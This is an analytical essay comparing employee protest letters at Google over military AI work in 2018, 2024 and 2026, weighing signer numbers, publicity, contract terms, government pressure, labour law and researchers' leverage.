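Almost the same share of staff signed each letter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018, so the roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were 4.7 percent of its staff. TIME reported that the signers of the 2024 letter made up about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff. Share of staff alone therefore cannot explain why Google gave up Maven but met none of the DeepMind requests.

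The letters look less alike when their signers are measured as a share of the whole company. Nearly 200 people were only about 0.1 percent of Alphabet's staff, based on its headcount the following March. The April 2026 letter against classified work had more than 600 signers, about 0.3 percent of a staff that had by then grown to 194,668 (Alphabet, 2026). It would have needed around 9,200 signers to match the Maven petition's share.

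| | Maven petition, 2018 | DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Classified-work letter, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000 | Nearly 200 | More than 600 |
| Share of staff | 4.7% of Alphabet | About 5% of DeepMind, 0.1% of Alphabet | 0.3% of Alphabet |
| Addressee | Google's chief executive | DeepMind's leaders | Google's chief executive |
| Demands | Cancel Maven; never build warfare technology | Investigate military use; cut it off; create a governance body | Refuse all classified AI work |
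| Publicity | Two months before Google announced its decision | Three months after the letter's date | One day before news of the agreement |
| Accompanying action | Resignations, a refusal by engineers, an academics' letter | None known | An earlier petition; resignations and a union request followed |
| Response | Debates with staff, then a promise to end the contract | Existing policies restated | Agreement defended as support for national security |
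| Result | Contract lapsed in 2019; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 | No request met after three months | Agreement went ahead |

The April 2026 letter helps test explanations for how the other two ended. It failed even though it was public, it went to the person who could decide, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. These advantages may still help, but they are not enough to win.

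Three letters cannot establish much more than that, because they differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. They are also not independent, since Google's managers and staff had both learned from what happened in 2018. The sample may be skewed too, because outsiders hear about the letters that leak but seldom about a manager who quietly drops a project after a few complaints.

### Numbers, publicity and resignations

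The simplest explanation is that 4,000 people are harder to ignore than 200. The April 2026 letter fits this explanation, since 600 people are still few for a company of Google's size.

Small groups sometimes win, though. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) analysed campaigns by AI researchers and tech workers between 2013 and 2019, including a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company. Only 50 people signed, but the university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The signers could withhold their own collaboration, and the university probably gave up little by making the promise. At Google, by contrast, thousands of signatures alone did not end Maven. The number of signatures probably matters most as a sign of what the signers might do next.

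The two letters also differed in publicity. Newspapers covered the Maven petition for two months before Google announced its decision. The press didn't report on the DeepMind letter until August 2024, two months after Lila Ibrahim had answered it, so management could reject it without public scrutiny.

Belfield argued that companies that sell to the public, like Google, are more sensitive to bad publicity than companies like Palantir, which rely on large clients. Google has since become somewhat more like Palantir in this respect. Google Cloud brought in $20.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 18 percent of Alphabet's revenue, up from 14 percent a year earlier.

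The April 2026 letter is weak evidence against publicity as an explanation, because the press had known about it for only a day when news of the agreement broke. Later events are better evidence. In 2018 bad press helped persuade Google to abandon a contract it had signed months before, but Google has kept the 2026 agreement through seven months of criticism. Publicity still works when Google has little to lose by giving way. The company soon backed down over its lifetime ban on disparagement, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad press may also have made management more hesitant in opposing the union.

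About a dozen employees also resigned over Maven, and engineers refused to build the air gap, while there were no known resignations over the DeepMind letter. Google could easily do without a dozen people, so their departure mattered mainly as a warning that others might follow.

That warning was plausible at the time. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, including 38 percent who strongly supported it, and only 9 percent opposed it.

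The survey also asked people who opposed a type of military work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Most said they would sign a petition, whether the work was autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies or military logistics. Thirty-one percent of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons.

These answers show how researchers felt soon after Maven, but they are a poor guide to what employees do. Saying in a survey that you would resign is easier than resigning. At Google, the Maven petition had more than 300 signatures for every known resignation. The comparison is imperfect because Maven was not an autonomous weapon. It was closer to the surveillance work, which 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed, compared with 58 percent for autonomous weapons. About 80 percent of respondents also worked in academia,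 where they were less likely to face the choice of whether to resign.

The few known resignations came after Google had signed the agreement, so the April 2026 letter is not evidence against their importance. Alexander Turner's guess about the effect of losing a few irreplaceable people remains untested.

### What Google would have had to give up

Google could leave Maven by letting a single contract run out. Project Nimbus is a general cloud service whose terms restrict Google's right to withdraw it.

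Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, treat this as a large part of the explanation. They studied 43 disputes over AI, including fights over benefit algorithms, facial recognition and data centres. Three researchers coded who objected, how the institution responded and how each dispute ended, using press reports, official statements and legal documents. They classify Maven as a case of abandonment that also brought institutional change, resolved within a year. They classify Nimbus as unresolved after more than five years, and argue that the contract made employee protest ineffective. Their cases do not include the DeepMind letter, although much of the letter's evidence concerned Nimbus.

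Pi and colleagues warn that victories in such disputes are often partial and reversible, but their classification makes the 2018 result look better than it was. The contract ran into 2019, and Google has since dropped the weapons pledge, the most important part of the institutional change.

They also suggest that protests against Nimbus were weaker because the harms had not yet happened and so were harder to attribute. This is less convincing, because the Maven signers were also warning about future harm, and they won. By 2024 the DeepMind signers could cite press reports of harm that was already happening, though they could not tie it to Google's technology.

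The contract is a better explanation, but it does not explain why Google did not even investigate. The April 2026 letter is stronger evidence against relying on this explanation. Its signers asked Google to turn down new work, which is easier than getting out of an existing commitment, and Google still went ahead.

The DeepMind signers probably also hurt their 2024 letter by sending it to DeepMind's leaders, who did not control Google Cloud's sales, although they could have pressed Google to investigate. The April 2026 letter went straight to Sundar Pichai and also failed, so sending the earlier one to him might not have changed the result.

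Government pressure explains the 2026 result much better than the 2024 one. When Google left Maven in 2018, the Pentagon did not punish it. By 2026 several rivals were accepting Pentagon deals like Google's, and the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing. Google could see that it might lose far more than one contract by refusing.

The Pentagon was not yet applying this pressure in May 2024, and the DeepMind letter was mostly about Israel. Competition may have played some part, since Amazon already shared Nimbus and might have taken over Google's work. But Amazon and Microsoft were also competing for military contracts in 2018, and Google left Maven anyway. The difference by 2026 was the threat of punishment.

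Belfield described the dispute over military AI as one in which the government, company managers and employees could each block a change. Managers and the government had apparently expected to settle the matter between themselves, and the employees surprised them. Google's decision to sign in 2026 shows that its employees had no veto.

### The job market and fear of dismissal

Software and AI workers were in a strong position in 2018. Belfield cites a 2018 New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. By May 2024, Google had carried out mass layoffs and just fired dozens of people over the Nimbus sit-ins.

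Fear probably kept some people from signing, but the share of DeepMind staff who signed their letter was still about the same as the share of Google staff who had signed the Maven petition. The DeepMind signers may have felt safer because their letter was internal and carefully worded. It is hard to tell how much fear affected the April 2026 letter. More than 600 people signed it, some of them senior. Fear could explain why more than 99 percent of the company did not, but those employees may equally have agreed with the deal, not cared, or never seen the letter.

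The job market does not fully explain 2018 either. Belfield notes that employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters that June against their companies' work with US immigration and border agencies, with less clear success. They worked in much the same job market as Google's staff. Alphabet has cut jobs since then, but AdExchanger's *Alphabet exceeds 100 billion in Q1 and its profits almost doubled* (2026) reported that its headcount had recovered and reached a record. This growth does little to reassure employees whose own jobs are at risk.

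US labour law gives these signers weaker protection than it gives people who protest about pay. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include political appeals beyond the workplace, provided they concern people's interests as employees. It added that at some point the connection to those interests becomes too weak for the appeal to be protected.

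A letter that objects only to what a customer does with a product probably falls outside the Act. The signers would have a stronger case if they also asked for the right to refuse the work or objected to the punishment of colleagues, because both concern their own working conditions.

Employees also risk being fired for publicly criticising their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's right to fire technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute. The Act also excludes supervisors, so many of the directors and vice presidents who signed in April 2026 probably had no protection under it. California, where Google is based, bars employers from threatening to fire employees to control their political activities, but it is unclear how far this law covers a protest against the employer's own contracts.

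The main federal rules were the same in 2018, so they cannot explain why the letters ended differently. But the dismissals of 2024 may have made employees more aware of how little protection they had.

### Do employees still have leverage?

Current and former Google employees told Nolan that their leverage had eroded, and blamed cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, a position paper with no new data, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers can still influence what companies build, and cites Maven as a precedent. But Reis accepts that these workers' resistance seems to have weakened in recent years.

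DeepMind staff gave Steinhorn a more optimistic account in December 2026. They said the lab's researchers were so hard to replace that human resources worried a lot about people leaving, and that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years. The technology also changes so quickly that it is difficult to train new people. Liguori argued that AI companies could not withstand strikes because models like Gemini need constant maintenance.

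Both accounts come mostly from people who want a union, and both help make the case for one, because organisers need colleagues to believe that they have lost power and that they can win it back. Steinhorn's sources were two anonymous union supporters and Liguori, so their claims about what worries management are second-hand.

The two views are compatible if they describe different people. Layoffs can weaken most of Google's workforce while a small group of researchers remains very hard to replace. Belfield attributed the successes of 2018 largely to the scarcity of AI specialists, though estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Belfield expected the supply to grow and warned that employees could lose power if their organisations moved from research towards implementation. DeepMind has moved towards implementation since Google merged it with Google Brain. The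 employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organise before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

Scarcity gives researchers the most leverage when they have a better place to go. In 2019 Demis Hassabis said that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose outcomes they disagreed with. That advice is harder to follow now that several of Google's main rivals have accepted similar Pentagon deals. An offer from OpenAI can help a researcher negotiate higher pay, but threatening to take it is unlikely to carry much weight in a dispute over military work. Anthropic is the main exception among the leading American labs, but it cannot hire everyone who objects.

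One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had always come from making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. Maven was a small contract at first, and Google could leave it without being punished. Pressure from the staff who object to the 2026 agreement has to outweigh Google's interest in a much larger cloud business and its risk of being treated like Anthropic. Most of the researchers who might be able to exert that much pressure have not threatened to leave.
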